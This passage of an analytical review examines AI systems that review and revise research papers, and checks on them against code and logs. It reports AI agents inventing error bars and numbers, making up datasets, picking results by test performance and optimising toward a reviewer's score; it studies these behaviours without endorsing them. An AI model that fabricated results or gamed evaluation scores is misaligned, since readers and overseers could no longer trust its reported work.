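Vats and colleagues didn't score the same manuscript repeatedly, so the noise in their reviewer is unknown. The 0.23 in the table comes from *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, where GPT-4o-mini rated the same abstracts three times. This figure is probably too low for AppliedScientist, because GPT-4o-mini gave most papers similar scores, while AppliedScientist's reviewer gives whole-number scores that vary a lot.

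Vats and colleagues published the full run of scores for ten papers. One paper went from 5 to 4, 3, 6, 7 and 6, and another from 7 to 5, 5, 7, 4 and 7. Within a paper, the five scores had a typical standard deviation of about 1.1. Some of that reflects real differences, since a revision can make a paper better or worse, so 1.1 is an upper limit on the noise. These are the ten papers' average scores:

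| Original | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Best of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 6.6 |

The gain is 1.3 points for the best version and 0.5 for the final version. Four of the ten originals scored at least 6, compared with seven of the final versions and all ten of the best versions.

An author who submits the highest-scoring version may also discard a more honest one. For example, if the agent revising the classifier paper ran the five repeats in round 3 and withdrew the claim to beat the baseline, the score might fall from 7 to 5, and the author would submit the round 2 version, which still made the claim.

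Scoring each version several times and averaging the scores would reduce noise but not correct a reviewer's bias. Averaging GPT-4o-mini's scores over up to five runs still produced verdicts that matched the true decisions barely more often than chance.

### What the rising average adds

The average score in each round is better evidence than the best score, because it includes every paper and doesn't select scores that are high by chance. Vats and colleagues report that the average across the 30 papers rose steadily, and that it rose in all five research areas, which is unlikely to be noise.

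The rise may be modest, however. For the ten papers with published scores, the first two revisions scored lower on average than the originals, and the 0.5-point gain by round 5 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to +1.3. Vats and colleagues say they chose these papers at random, but the ten contain 13 of the 18 idea weaknesses, so they are probably harder to improve than the other 20. The gain is also close to the 0.45 points that Baumann and colleagues obtained by rewriting papers without running anything. The two studies used different papers and reviewers, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no evidence that experiments raise scores much more than rewording does.

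The charts for individual research areas exaggerate the rise because they start from the human reviewers' average score and continue with scores from the AI reviewer, which is more generous. On the ten papers, the originals averaged 3.9 from the human reviewers and 5.3 from the AI reviewer. A chart drawn this way would climb from 3.9 to 5.0 in the first round, although the AI reviewer's own average fell from 5.3 to 5.0.

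### Whether the reviewer's guidance helped

Papers revised with the AI reviewer's criticism improved much more than papers the scientist revised on its own. Noise and repeated attempts affect both conditions, so they can't explain the difference. The AI-start papers ended with nearly the same average as the human-start papers, which suggests the original ICLR reviews weren't essential.

But in this comparison the reviewer that guided the revisions also scored them. Its criticism may have led to better papers, or the scientist may have learned from it what this reviewer rewards. The scientist also sees the score of its previous version. In the self-revision condition it sees neither the score nor the criticism, so it would be at a disadvantage even if its papers were just as good.

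To check for this, Vats and colleagues had the Stanford Agentic Reviewer score every version from the human-start condition, without showing the scientist the results. The average score rose from 5.50 to 6.15, and 19 revised papers scored at least 6, compared with three originals. The improvement therefore wasn't limited to scores from the reviewer the scientist had revised for, although the gain with the outside reviewer was little more than half as large.

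How much the 0.65 gain is inflated depends on which reviewer's scores were used to pick the best version of each paper. The results for the ten papers suggest that Vats and colleagues picked the version their own reviewer had rated highest, then looked up its Stanford score. If so, luck in the Stanford scores didn't affect the choice, and the gain needs little correction. If they instead picked the version with the highest Stanford score, the gain is inflated in the same way as the 1.16. The Stanford score rose for seven of the ten papers, fell for two and stayed the same for one.

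The Stanford reviewer didn't score the papers from the self-revision condition. Its scores would have shown whether guided papers are still better when neither the scientist nor its guide can influence the scoring.

Vats and colleagues conclude that the agreement between the two reviewers reflects "genuine gains in paper quality". That goes beyond their evidence, because no human expert rated the revised papers. People checked only the AI judge of reviews and the novelty objections. The two AI reviewers read only the manuscript and could easily share a preference for papers with more tables and baselines. They also can't check whether the new numbers came from the runs, though someone could by comparing them with the code and results that the scientist saves.

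### Against the authors' own revisions

A stricter test is whether an AI system revises a paper as well as its authors did. *Can AI Revise Research Papers with Human Review Feedback?* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReviseBench, a benchmark for this. The system gets a real paper with its human reviews, and it can change the code, run experiments and rewrite the text. Luo and colleagues compare its revision with the camera-ready version, the final paper that the authors prepared for publication.

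Even the strongest language models won fewer than 10% of these comparisons. Luo and colleagues found that the models made only incremental changes, revised unprofessionally and may have fabricated data. The possible fabrication matters most here because a model that can run an experiment can still invent its result. Access to the code therefore makes Reply C possible but doesn't prevent Reply B.

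This result is compatible with the gains in AppliedScientist, because AppliedScientist compares a revised paper only with the original, not with what the authors could have done. ReviseBench also gives the system one attempt at a fixed set of human reviews, while AppliedScientist gives it a new review after each of five attempts. Authors know their project and may already have unpublished results, so their revisions are hard to beat. Luo and colleagues published their results in July 2026, and newer models would probably beat the authors more often.

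### A loop that stops at a score of 8

*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes the problem from a published machine-learning paper, tries to beat the published method and writes its own paper about the result, rather than revising other people's papers. It succeeded on 86 of 107 problems. Its review loop resembles the one in AppliedScientist.

After ScientistTwo drafts a paper, an AI reviewer called ScholarPeer criticises it and scores it from 1 to 10. If the score is below 8, one agent plans extra experiments to answer the criticisms, another writes the code and runs them, and a third adds the results to the paper. ScholarPeer then reviews the new version. The loop ends when the score reaches 8 or after two rounds.

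Nam and colleagues measured the effect on 49 papers, using ScholarPeer and, as an outside reviewer, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer:

| Rounds of review and new experiments | ScholarPeer score | Accepted by ScholarPeer | Stanford score | Accepted by Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 46.9% | 5.6 | 49.0% |
| One | 6.9 | 79.6% | 5.8 | 73.5% |
| Two | 7.6 | 93.9% | 5.7 | 69.4% |

ScholarPeer's average score rose by 2.4 points, while the average from Stanford's outside reviewer rose by 0.1. The first round still raised the number of papers above Stanford's threshold from 24 to 36, probably because many drafts were just below it and needed only a small improvement. The second round raised ScholarPeer's score by another 0.7 points, but two fewer papers passed with Stanford. That drop could be chance, but the second round showed no benefit with the outside reviewer.

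Nam and colleagues acknowledge that rising ScholarPeer scores are unsurprising, because ScientistTwo revises in response to ScholarPeer's reviews. The stopping rule also biases the scores, because a paper that passes by luck leaves the loop while the others get another try, as in LLM-REVal. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, concludes that a biased reviewer that can be gamed can't be the final check in a closed loop unless something else verifies its verdict. Here the Stanford scores provide that verification, and they suggest that most of the 2.4 points are specific to ScholarPeer.

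This experiment, like AppliedScientist's, has no condition in which the system responds to the reviews only by rewriting, so the first-round gain could come from the added experiments, better wording, or both.

ScientistTwo can also change the method itself. After the loop, another agent decides whether the paper is good enough for a leading conference, and if not, the system modifies the method and tests it again. In Nam and colleagues' example, the task was to make a language model forget selected training data. The published method scored 0.705 overall, ScientistTwo's first method 0.897 and the modified one 0.916. A reviser that can only edit text can't produce such a gain. But the system keeps a modified method only if its results are better, and picking the better of two benchmark results favours lucky runs, just as picking the best review score does.

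Unlike Vats and colleagues, Nam and colleagues asked people to judge the finished papers. Nine experienced reviewers rated 33 of them against accepted human-written papers, on a scale where 3 means equally good and higher numbers favour ScientistTwo. The overall score was 3.0. The AI-written papers did best on baselines and benchmarks (3.5) and ablations (3.3), and slightly worse than the human papers on the soundness of the method (2.9). We would expect strong experiments if the loop helps, but the reviewers didn't see the drafts from before the loop, so their ratings can't show how much it contributed. ScientistTwo is also far more expensive than AppliedScientist. A paper costs $3,765 on average and takes two to three days.

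Running the experiments doesn't guarantee that the paper describes them correctly. Nam and colleagues audited the papers against their code and could reproduce every reported score. But until they added an agent that checks the text against the code and corrects the method section, 11 of 49 papers described a different method from the one the code ran.

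## Why can reviews and scores improve while the science does not?

Catching the wrong method descriptions in ScientistTwo's papers required checking them against the code, which a reviewer with only the paper can't do.

### Two studies with the same manuscript

Let *s* stand for everything in a study: the data, the code, every run and its logs. Writing turns the study into a manuscript, *m* = *W*(*s*). A manuscript-only reviewer *R* reads *m* and may also use background knowledge, but has no other access to the study. Therefore:

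if *W*(*s*₁) = *W*(*s*₂), then *R*(*W*(*s*₁)) = *R*(*W*(*s*₂))

If the review varies from one reading to the next, both studies have the same probability of getting any particular review.

Suppose one team trains each of the two image classifiers five times and gets 84.1 ± 0.3 and 82.9 ± 0.2. Another team trains each classifier once and invents the same error bars, as in Reply B. If the two manuscripts are identical, the reviewer has no basis for treating them differently. A more capable model or a human expert would have the same problem. Questioning the authors doesn't help if they answer only in words, because both teams can write that they used five seeds.

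The reviewer can still consider how common each kind of team is. If 95 of 100 papers with such a table come from honest teams, the reviewer should be 95% confident in it. If automated systems then add 50 papers with invented error bars, only 95 of 150 come from honest teams, and the reviewer's confidence should fall to 63%.

Few unsound papers are exact copies of sound ones, however. Invented numbers may contradict another table or look too neat. For a reviewer sorting an even mix of sound and unsound papers, the highest possible accuracy is:

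½ × (1 + *d*)

Here *d* is the total variation distance between the distributions of manuscripts from sound and unsound studies. It is 0 if both kinds of study produce the same mix of manuscripts, in which case the reviewer can only guess. It is 1 if no manuscript could come from both, in which case a perfect reader would always be right. The value depends on the kind of failure. For mathematical proofs *d* is 1, because two identical proofs are either both right or both wrong.

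### When a revision loop pursues a mixed score

Suppose an AI reviewer's score is the average of two marks out of 10, one for how strong the evidence looks and one for presentation. Fidelity has no mark of its own, so it affects the score only if it changes how the paper looks. The marks below for the classifier paper are invented.

| Version | Apparent evidence | Presentation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
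| Original | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Clearer writing | 5 | 8 | 6.5 |
| Invented error bars | 7 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Five real repeats, claim withdrawn | 4 | 6 | 5.0 |

A loop that keeps only changes that raise the score would keep the clearer writing and the invented error bars, reach 7.5, and reject the real repeats, even if nobody intended this. Time also favors rewriting, since rewriting a paragraph takes seconds and repeating an experiment can take days. The loop can still improve the science if a real experiment raises the evidence mark, as a successful one often would.

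Good presentation can be a useful sign of good research before anyone optimises for it, because careful researchers also tend to write carefully. *Science or Slop?* (Oh, Lee et al., 2026) measured six patterns of "scientific slop" that make a paper's reasoning hard to follow, such as tables that no other section mentions, sentences that repeat earlier sections, and citations that don't explain how the cited work relates to the paper. Among ICLR submissions, papers with more of these patterns got lower scores from human reviewers, and the patterns separated rejected from accepted papers better than chance in every year from 2017 to 2025.

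Oh and colleagues then gave a language model the definitions and locations of these patterns and had it revise AI-generated papers. The slop scores fell, sometimes below the average for human-written papers, but the reasoning often did not improve. In one paper, the model removed a repeated sentence along with four citations. In another, it filled the conclusion with references to three sections, three tables and two figures, most of which supported no particular claim. Their method, SciSlopHarness, checks each edit against the experiment records to prevent this.

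Many automated research systems use the same kind of judgment to set the goal and to confirm success. *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems* (2026) examined the public documentation of 21 such systems for what each one optimises, what validates its work, what it produces, and whether these functions are kept apart. It didn't rate the problem as mitigated in any system. The AI Scientist v2, the successor to The AI Scientist, optimises an internal review score and relies on its own automated evaluation. ARIS got a milder rating for validation because models from different companies review one another's work. These ratings cover how the systems are designed, not how often the design leads to bad papers.

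### Telling AI papers from human ones

Oh and colleagues also tested whether AI reviewers prefer human papers to AI-generated ones. Their benchmark, SciSlopBench, pairs each of 390 AI-generated papers with a human-written paper that addresses the same research problem and was accepted by a leading venue. Of the AI-generated papers, 143 came from FARS, an automated research system, and 247 from Agents4Science 2025, an event where AI systems acted as authors and reviewers.

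| Method | Pairs in which it ranked the human paper higher |
|---|---|
| Reviewer from The AI Scientist | 61.5% |
| CycleReviewer | 68.5% |
| Binoculars, a detector of AI-written text | 68.7% |
| The six slop measures combined | 85.9% |
| Unmentioned sections, tables and figures alone | 90.5% |

The better AI reviewer preferred the AI-generated paper in nearly a third of the pairs, compared with the half expected from guessing. The human papers had passed peer review at leading venues and many of the AI papers had not, which should have made the choice easier. Current models would probably do better, though, because CycleReviewer has only 8 billion parameters and the other reviewer ran on Qwen2.5-32B, from 2024.

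The test also doesn't measure fidelity, since an AI-generated paper may be more accurate than a human one. The most successful measure counts how often sections refer to one another's contents, and the sections of a paper with invented results could do this perfectly.

### Auditing papers with and without the records

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *The more you automate, the less you see*, measured how much the records add. They audited Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that can take a machine-learning project from idea to finished paper. They invented a task so that the systems couldn't know the answers from their training data. In this task, a hidden rule accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes. For example, it might accept only sequences with exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol. The systems had to develop and test methods for predicting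 whether the rule would accept a sequence.

In an experiment reported in the preprint *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025), the researchers secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels, so no honest method could be expected to score above 80% or 70%, respectively. Four of The AI Scientist v2's 20 runs reported scores between 97% and 100%. In these runs, the system had used only part of the supplied data or made up its own dataset, rather than training on the test data. Its papers sometimes didn't mention this, so a reader would see an excellent result on what appeared to be the assigned benchmark.

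Another experiment tested how the systems choose which results to report. The researchers gave each system's selection step five candidate projects, ranked by their results on training and validation data, which are used to develop a method before the final test. They then swapped the test results so that the best candidate had the worst test result and the worst had the best. After the swap, The AI Scientist v2 picked the best candidate 31.5% of the time, down from 82.0%, and the worst candidate 49.0% of the time, up from 0%. Agent Laboratory changed less, picking the best candidate 43.5% of the time, down from 78.5%. Readers of the resulting paper may not learn about the four projects that weren't selected.

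Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah then built an auditor, a language model with written rules for spotting each type of failure. They tested it on equal numbers of projects with and without failures. Given only the paper, the auditor was right 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing, with an F1 score of 0.42. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 81.5% of the time, with an F1 score of 0.81.

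Some of the failures had occurred naturally and the researchers had planted others. The preprint, which covers four types of failure and has slightly lower overall figures, gives the accuracy for each type:

| Failure | Origin of the examples | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of benchmark | Natural | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Selecting results by test performance | Natural | 53.5% | 70.0% |
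| Test data used in training | Planted | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of metrics | Planted | 49.0% | 73.5% |

The planted failures exaggerate the benefit of the records. The researchers planted the use of test data in training by changing the code and the logs. If they left the paper unchanged, the failure wasn't visible there, and an auditor who read only the paper could do no better than chance. The natural failures are a fairer test, and for these the records added 15 to 17 points, compared with 25 to 35 for the planted ones.

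The near-chance result also comes from only one auditor, which in the preprint was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from 2025. A better reader might find more clues in the same papers, so the 53.7% accuracy implies only that *d* in the formula above is at least about 0.07.

Even with the records, the auditor in the preprint caught 78.3% of the failures but also flagged 30.0% of the clean projects. If one project in ten had a failure, 1,000 projects would produce 78 correct flags and 270 false ones, so a person would still have to check each flag. If a failure left no trace in the logs or code, the auditor would be no more able to detect it than a reader of the paper.

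### Wrong numbers in finished papers

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, independently tested the original AI Scientist, which the company Sakana AI announced in 2024. They ran it on GPT-4o and asked it to make recommender systems (programs that suggest films or products) use less energy. They gave it a simple algorithm and a standard set of film ratings to start from.

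Five of the 12 proposed experiments failed because of coding errors, and the other seven produced papers. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that four of those papers contained wrong or invented numbers.

Any careful reader could have noticed some of the other faults. The papers cited a median of five works, and some had missing figures or the placeholder "Conclusions Here". One experiment meant to save energy reported better accuracy but used more computing power. A wrong number in a results table is harder to notice without the run's output. Beel and colleagues warn that reviewers who read superficially might struggle to tell these papers from human ones.

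This was a small test of an older system on one topic, but a newer system, FARS, still produced some of the same faults. In *FARS* (2026), human reviewers who could inspect the artefacts behind the system's papers most often criticised the design of the experiments (22.7%), including unfair comparisons and unfavourable runs left out of the paper. Next came contradictory numbers in the abstract, tables and figures (13.1%). They also found code that didn't match the paper, numbers they couldn't trace to any run, and references to works that don't exist. *FARS* argues that an evaluation based only on the text or a score would miss these last three faults. That is plausible for the mismatched code and untraceable numbers, but anyone with a search engine can check a reference, and an attentive reader can notice contradictory numbers.

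Authors can also deceive AI reviewers deliberately, and tests have shown that this often works.

### What reading the manuscript does catch

Many errors do leave traces on the page, and AI systems now find a large share of them. These are some of the best results on benchmarks of errors in papers:

| Test | Errors | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| SPOT (2025) | 91 real errors in 83 published papers | o3: 21.1% |
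| Mathematics and computer science part of SPOT (2026) | 29 real errors in equations and proofs | Google's Paper Assistant Tool: 89.7% |
| FLAWS (2025) | 713 planted errors, one per paper | GPT-5: 39.1% within ten guesses |
| Zubeldia and colleagues (2026) | 180 planted errors in machine-learning papers | 72.2%, reached by Claude Opus 4.7 without tools |
| *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) | 100 planted errors | GPT-5.5: 71% |

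Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, built the SPOT benchmark from papers whose authors had acknowledged an error, either by withdrawing the paper or in reply to a public comment. OpenAI's o3 found 21.1% of these errors, and only 6.1% of the errors it reported were among them. The other models did worse. Son and colleagues counted the rest of the reported errors as false alarms, although some may have been real.

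The Paper Assistant Tool's 89.7% isn't directly comparable with o3's 21.1%. Jayaram and colleagues kept only errors in equations and proofs, leaving out the duplicated images that o3 never found. They also used a more lenient grader, which accepted a different description of the same error. Even o3 had found 62.6% of SPOT's equation and proof errors when given four attempts. Newer models are clearly better, though, since Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half of the 29 errors in one attempt without the tool. In a pure mathematics paper on Banach spaces, Gemini without the tool accepted a false claim. The tool disproved the claim by constructing a counterexample, which invalidated the main theorem.

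In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 identify the main claims of papers accepted at ICML 2025 and alter the text to undermine one of them. They removed errors that seemed too easy to find, including any that the model that planted them could find again. With ten guesses, GPT-5 found the planted error 39.1% of the time, but its first guess was right only 9.0% of the time, so a reviewer using it would usually spend time checking wrong guesses. These low scores are weak evidence of how often models catch ordinary mistakes, because only about 5% of the errors GPT-5 planted passed the filtering.

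*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tests more recent models. GPT-5.5 caught 71 of 100 planted errors at about 30 cents per paper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 60, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52 and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 42. But GPT-5.5 reported 512 problems in total. Some of the others may have been real flaws in the original papers, but an author would have to check them all.

Better designs help most with errors that can't be found by reading one passage alone. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) tested OpenAIReview, a system that keeps a running summary as it reads. OpenAIReview found 10 to 18 percentage points more of the errors in claims, reasoning and experiments than the same models did with a single prompt. For altered mathematical symbols, detection rose only from 45.8% to 47.3%. Zubeldia and colleagues found that detection usually rose as errors became more blatant.

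These results are strong evidence that manuscript-only review can check some of the science. They don't contradict the formal argument, because the benchmarks contain mostly errors that a reader could detect. Son and colleagues removed errors that only outside data or code could reveal, and Xi and colleagues instructed the models to plant errors detectable from the text alone. So a reviewer that found every error in SPOT and FLAWS could still accept the error bars in Reply B.

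### A model of authors and reviewers

If reviewers reward papers that only look good, authors have a reason to write more of them. Reviewers then have more to read and less time to check each paper. Liu and colleagues describe this process with an evolutionary game, a mathematical model in which people gradually adopt whichever strategy benefits them more.

Authors choose between acceptance-oriented research, designed mainly to get published, and exploratory research, which is less certain to be well received. Reviewers choose between careful assessment and proxy assessment, which relies on easily checked signals such as familiar presentation or an automated score. People and AI systems can follow any of these strategies.

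Let *x* be the share of authors doing acceptance-oriented research and *y* the share of reviews done by proxy. The first equation gives the advantage of acceptance-oriented research for an author, and the second gives the advantage of proxy assessment for a reviewer:

author's advantage = α + β*y*

reviewer's advantage = γ + κ*x*

The constant α is the advantage of acceptance-oriented research when every review is careful, including any savings in resources. The constant β measures how much that advantage grows as proxy reviews spread. For reviewers, γ compares the time that proxy assessment saves with the value of an accurate review when no author does acceptance-oriented research. The constant κ measures how much more attractive proxy assessment becomes as acceptance-oriented papers add to the workload.

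Liu and colleagues illustrate the first equation with invented numbers. Acceptance is worth 1, acceptance-oriented research costs 0.1 and exploratory research costs 0.2. An author's payoff is the chance of acceptance minus the cost:

| | All reviews careful | All reviews by proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance-oriented research | 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35 | 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55 |
| Exploratory research | 0.65 − 0.2 = 0.45 | 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.25 |
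| Author's advantage | −0.10 | +0.30 |

So α is −0.1 and β is 0.4. Acceptance-oriented research becomes the better strategy for authors once more than a quarter of reviews are by proxy (0.1/0.4). For reviewers, Liu and colleagues set γ to −0.2 and κ to 0.4, so proxy assessment becomes the better strategy once more than half of authors do acceptance-oriented research (0.2/0.4).

Each strategy spreads at a rate that depends on its advantage:

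d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(α + β*y*)

d*y*/d*t* = ρ*y*(1 − *y*)(γ + κ*x*)

Here ρ sets how fast reviewers adapt compared with authors. If α and γ are negative but α + β and γ + κ are positive, the model has two stable outcomes. In one, every author does exploratory research and every review is careful. In the other, every author does acceptance-oriented research and every review is by proxy. Which one a community reaches depends on where it starts and how fast each group adapts. In either outcome, a few people who switch strategy do worse than everyone else, so the outcome persists.

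With these numbers, authors have a 65% chance of acceptance in both outcomes, so publication counts look the same. Liu and colleagues assume that an accepted exploratory paper is worth 1 to science and an accepted acceptance-oriented paper 0.6. The scientific value per submission is then 0.65 in the careful outcome and 0.39 in the proxy one. This loss depends on the assumed values. If an acceptance-oriented paper were worth 1.2, the proxy outcome would be better, at 0.78, even though everyone behaves as before.

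A community stuck in the proxy outcome can recover if the incentives change enough. In the example, it recovers if more than 75% of submissions get an independently funded careful review, or if the reward for careful reviewing exceeds 0.2. Temporary support can also work, but only if it lasts until careful reviewing and exploratory research are worthwhile without it.

Making papers easier to write can make the careful outcome unstable even if reviewing doesn't get worse. When Liu and colleagues let acceptance-oriented authors submit two papers for every exploratory one, acceptance-oriented research brought greater rewards even when all reviews were careful, so the careful outcome was no longer stable.

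The model is a warning about a possible mechanism, and Liu and colleagues say it is not a forecast for any particular conference. It sorts research and reviewing into two types each, and its numbers are illustrative, not measured. When Liu and colleagues limited how many papers the conference accepts, as real conferences do, about 25% of authors in the careful outcome were acceptance-oriented.

Testing the model would require measuring β and κ. LLM-REVal suggests that β could be positive, since its AI reviewers scored papers with invented results above human-written ones, but it was a simulation. Submissions to ICLR rose from 11,672 in 2025 to 19,809 in 2026, so reviewers as a group have more to read. That doesn't show whether they check each paper less carefully, which κ would measure. AI could also lower κ, since proxy assessment saves a reviewer less time if tools make careful checking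 faster.

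## How can review and revision be tied to the evidence?

Faster ways to check a paper would make people less tempted to judge it by its appearance. Developers have built several, and most give the reviewer or reviser something to compare the finished text with.

### Checking every edit against the records

Oh and colleagues designed SciSlopHarness to remove their six patterns of "scientific slop" from AI-generated papers without changing the science. It revises a paper for up to three rounds, each with four steps:

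1. Software measures the six patterns and lists up to eight places where each occurs.
2. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, edits the paper using this list and written advice on repairing each pattern. It gets no target score, and it may leave a listed place alone if the repair would add text the argument doesn't need.
3. A second model, Claude Sonnet 5, compares each changed paragraph with the original manuscript, the code and the result files, and keeps or rejects it. If a paragraph mixes supported and unsupported changes, the old wording returns in full.
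4. The software measures the paper again. In the next round, the editor also sees which changes the second model rejected and why.

Oh and colleagues ran the system on the 390 AI-generated papers in SciSlopBench and compared it with four other methods that used the same editing model. Three gave the model only general instructions or a general review, while the fourth specified which faults the software had found and where. The table shows how far the revised papers were from the human-written ones on average, summed over the six measures.

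| Method | Distance from human papers |
|---|---|
| No revision | 1.78 |
| One general prompt | 1.68 |
| General review, then editing | 1.48 |
| Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent | 1.40 |
| Editor told the measured faults | 2.31 |
| SciSlopHarness | 0.52 |

General revision left most of the faults in place. Telling the editor about the measured faults made the total worse, because it pushed three measures far past the human average. This method also deleted citations, added empty cross-references and invented evidence. One paper reported only average results, so the editor made up a worked example about a rubber ball falling five metres. The editor in SciSlopHarness also made up an example for that paper, but the second model rejected it, and the final version states that the claims rest on aggregate scores.

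SciSlopHarness closed 63% of the gap that Claude Code left, but the comparison is uneven on half of the measures. SciSlopHarness can erase text inside figures, and its rivals can't. It also earns half credit when a paper states that it has no example. On the measure of whether claims follow their supporting context, all four rivals have exactly the same score as the unrevised papers, which suggests that nobody rescored the papers after the rivals revised them. On the other three measures, SciSlopHarness closed 53% of the gap, still a large improvement.

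Oh and colleagues also tested the system without the second model and its check against the records. The papers then scored slightly closer to human ones, but in 23% of rounds the edits broke a basic rule, for example by losing a citation or a reported number. The full system's edits never broke these rules.

In the classifier example, this check would block Reply B, because no result file contains the invented "± 0.3". It wouldn't produce Reply C, because the editor must leave the experiments as they are. The check also misses mistakes already in the manuscript or the result files, because the second model treats both as true. The method needs authors who kept their records, but most of the 247 papers from Agents4Science came as PDFs, so for those the second model probably had only the original text to check against.

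Economic theory has no experiment logs, but *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes a similar check for it. Every important claim must pass an adversarial verifier, a numerical test with an independent program, and a reviewer before a paper states it as established. Unproven claims stay in a separate ledger. In the worked example, the reviewer rejected one of the project's goals, which the project then recorded as a negative result.

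### Tying each criticism to a place in the paper

A reviewer's criticism can also lack evidence. *DeepReviewer 2.0* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first lists the manuscript's claims, the evidence for each, the risks and the points to verify. It then searches the literature and attaches each comment to a specific passage, with evidence and a suggested action. The system releases the review only if it contains enough such comments.

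On 134 ICLR 2025 submissions, DeepReviewer 2.0 covered 37.3% of the major issues, compared with 23.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also won 71.6% of blind comparisons with the human reviews. It ran on a general model without extra training, so the gain came from the review procedure.

Anchoring makes vague or mistaken comments easy to spot, because the author can go straight to the passage. It costs little, and the developers offer a free online version. But people who install the software themselves may get less than Weng and colleagues describe. The instructions for ResearAI's *DeepReviewer 2.0* list settings that require at least ten comments and three literature searches, but the check that enforces these minimums is off by default. The literature search is also off by default, and without it the system can't compare the paper with earlier work.

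A minimum of ten comments is also a questionable target, since a reviewer that finds four real problems must then find six more. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) presents EquiReview-R, a system that treats an unjustified major objection as an error, just like a missed one. It calls a concern major only if resolving it could affect a principal claim, a central result or the credibility of the main evaluation. In *ProReviewer* (2026), every strength and weakness in the system's review must refer to evidence that the agent logged while reading.

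Tying a comment to a passage doesn't help much when the criticism is that something is missing. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) used the model Grok 4.5 to check reviewers' claims about 101 papers from NeurIPS 2021. The model could call a claim refuted only if it quoted at least eight consecutive words from the paper. In 89.1% of the 1,164 refuted claims, the reviewer had assumed that the paper lacked something. Some of those reviewers may have been right at the time, because researchers could add material to their accepted papers before publication. Still, the test suggests an easy safeguard: search the paper for a contradicting passage before sending any comment that says something is missing.

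DeepReviewer 2.0 builds its list of claims from the manuscript alone, so it can point to the sentence containing an invented error bar but can't detect that nobody ran the experiment.

### Running the work again

The most direct check is to repeat the research. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked AI agents to replicate 20 leading ICML 2024 papers without seeing the authors' code. Each agent had to write its own code and a script that produced the results, and the researchers then ran the script on a fresh machine. An AI judge graded the replications against 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria, which the researchers developed with the papers' authors. The best agent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, machine-learning PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, and OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%.

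Scores are now far higher, but they usually come from a cheaper version called Code-Dev, in which the judge reads the code but nobody runs it. Qwen reported in August 2026 that its Qwen3.8-Max scored 93.0 in this mode, GPT-5.6 Sol 90.5 and Claude Fable 5 88.8. Starace and colleagues found only a weak correlation between Code-Dev and the full test (0.48 for o1), so these scores show that models can write plausible code for a paper's method, but are much weaker evidence that they can reproduce its results.

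PaperBenchX, a newer benchmark by UniPat AI, supports that caution. According to *ChatGPT踢到铁板了！能破解千禧数学难题，但论文复现率低至13.98%？* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, fully reproduced 13 of the benchmark's 93 replication tasks (14%). The article also warns that a matching number can come from the wrong physical model, or from a simulation that stopped before its result had settled.

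Replication from scratch can expose errors in the authors' code, because the agent doesn't use it. It also exposes missing details, which is why Starace and colleagues had to ask the authors for clarifications. But it is expensive, since grading one attempt cost about $66, on top of the agent's own computing. And as long as the best agents fail at most replications, a failed attempt is weak evidence against a paper. Training may make agents better at this. Hughes (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, reports that Faraday, a fairly small model trained on replication, beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on papers it hadn't seen.

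Running a paper's own code is easier. *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that splits a paper into separate claims and checks each against the literature, the derivations, the experimental design and the code. For some claims it also runs the code. A result counts only if the run used the same data, metric and model as the claim. The system may fix broken dependencies or file paths, but it may not change the experiment. It labels each claim supported, flawed, questioned or unverified, and leaves the decision about the paper to the human reviewer.

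In one example, FactReview ran the code from a paper on generating 3D city scenes from text instructions. It used the same scene with two instructions, "university campus" and "industrial district", and the program passed identical descriptions to the part that draws the scene for both. A model that assessed the paper's claim in a single call, without running any code, had labelled it supported.

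Yue and colleagues tested FactReview on 300 papers. Of the claims that annotators considered flawed or questionable, it wrongly labelled 6.8% as supported, compared with 15.3% for OpenAI's coding agent Codex and 23.4% for DeepReviewer 2.0. The annotators started from a list of claims that FactReview's software extracted, which may have favoured FactReview.

Running code explains only a small part of this lead. Only 28 of the papers had code, and FactReview got valid evidence from running it for eight of them. Missing data or model files, incompatible software and crashes stopped most of the others. On those 28 papers, running the code lowered the rate of wrongly supported claims from 8.0% to 6.5%. Having a program reach the verdicts by applying fixed rules to the evidence mattered more. When Yue and colleagues let the language model apply the same rules, the error rate over all papers rose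 from 6.8% to 12.4%.

FactReview's model calls cost $3.20 per paper on average, and the total was $14.40 per paper when an experiment was completed. In a trial with ten graduate students, reviewers using FactReview found 9.4 known problems per paper in 25 minutes, compared with 5.6 in 96 minutes without it. If that holds for experienced reviewers, FactReview would let them check papers more carefully in less time.

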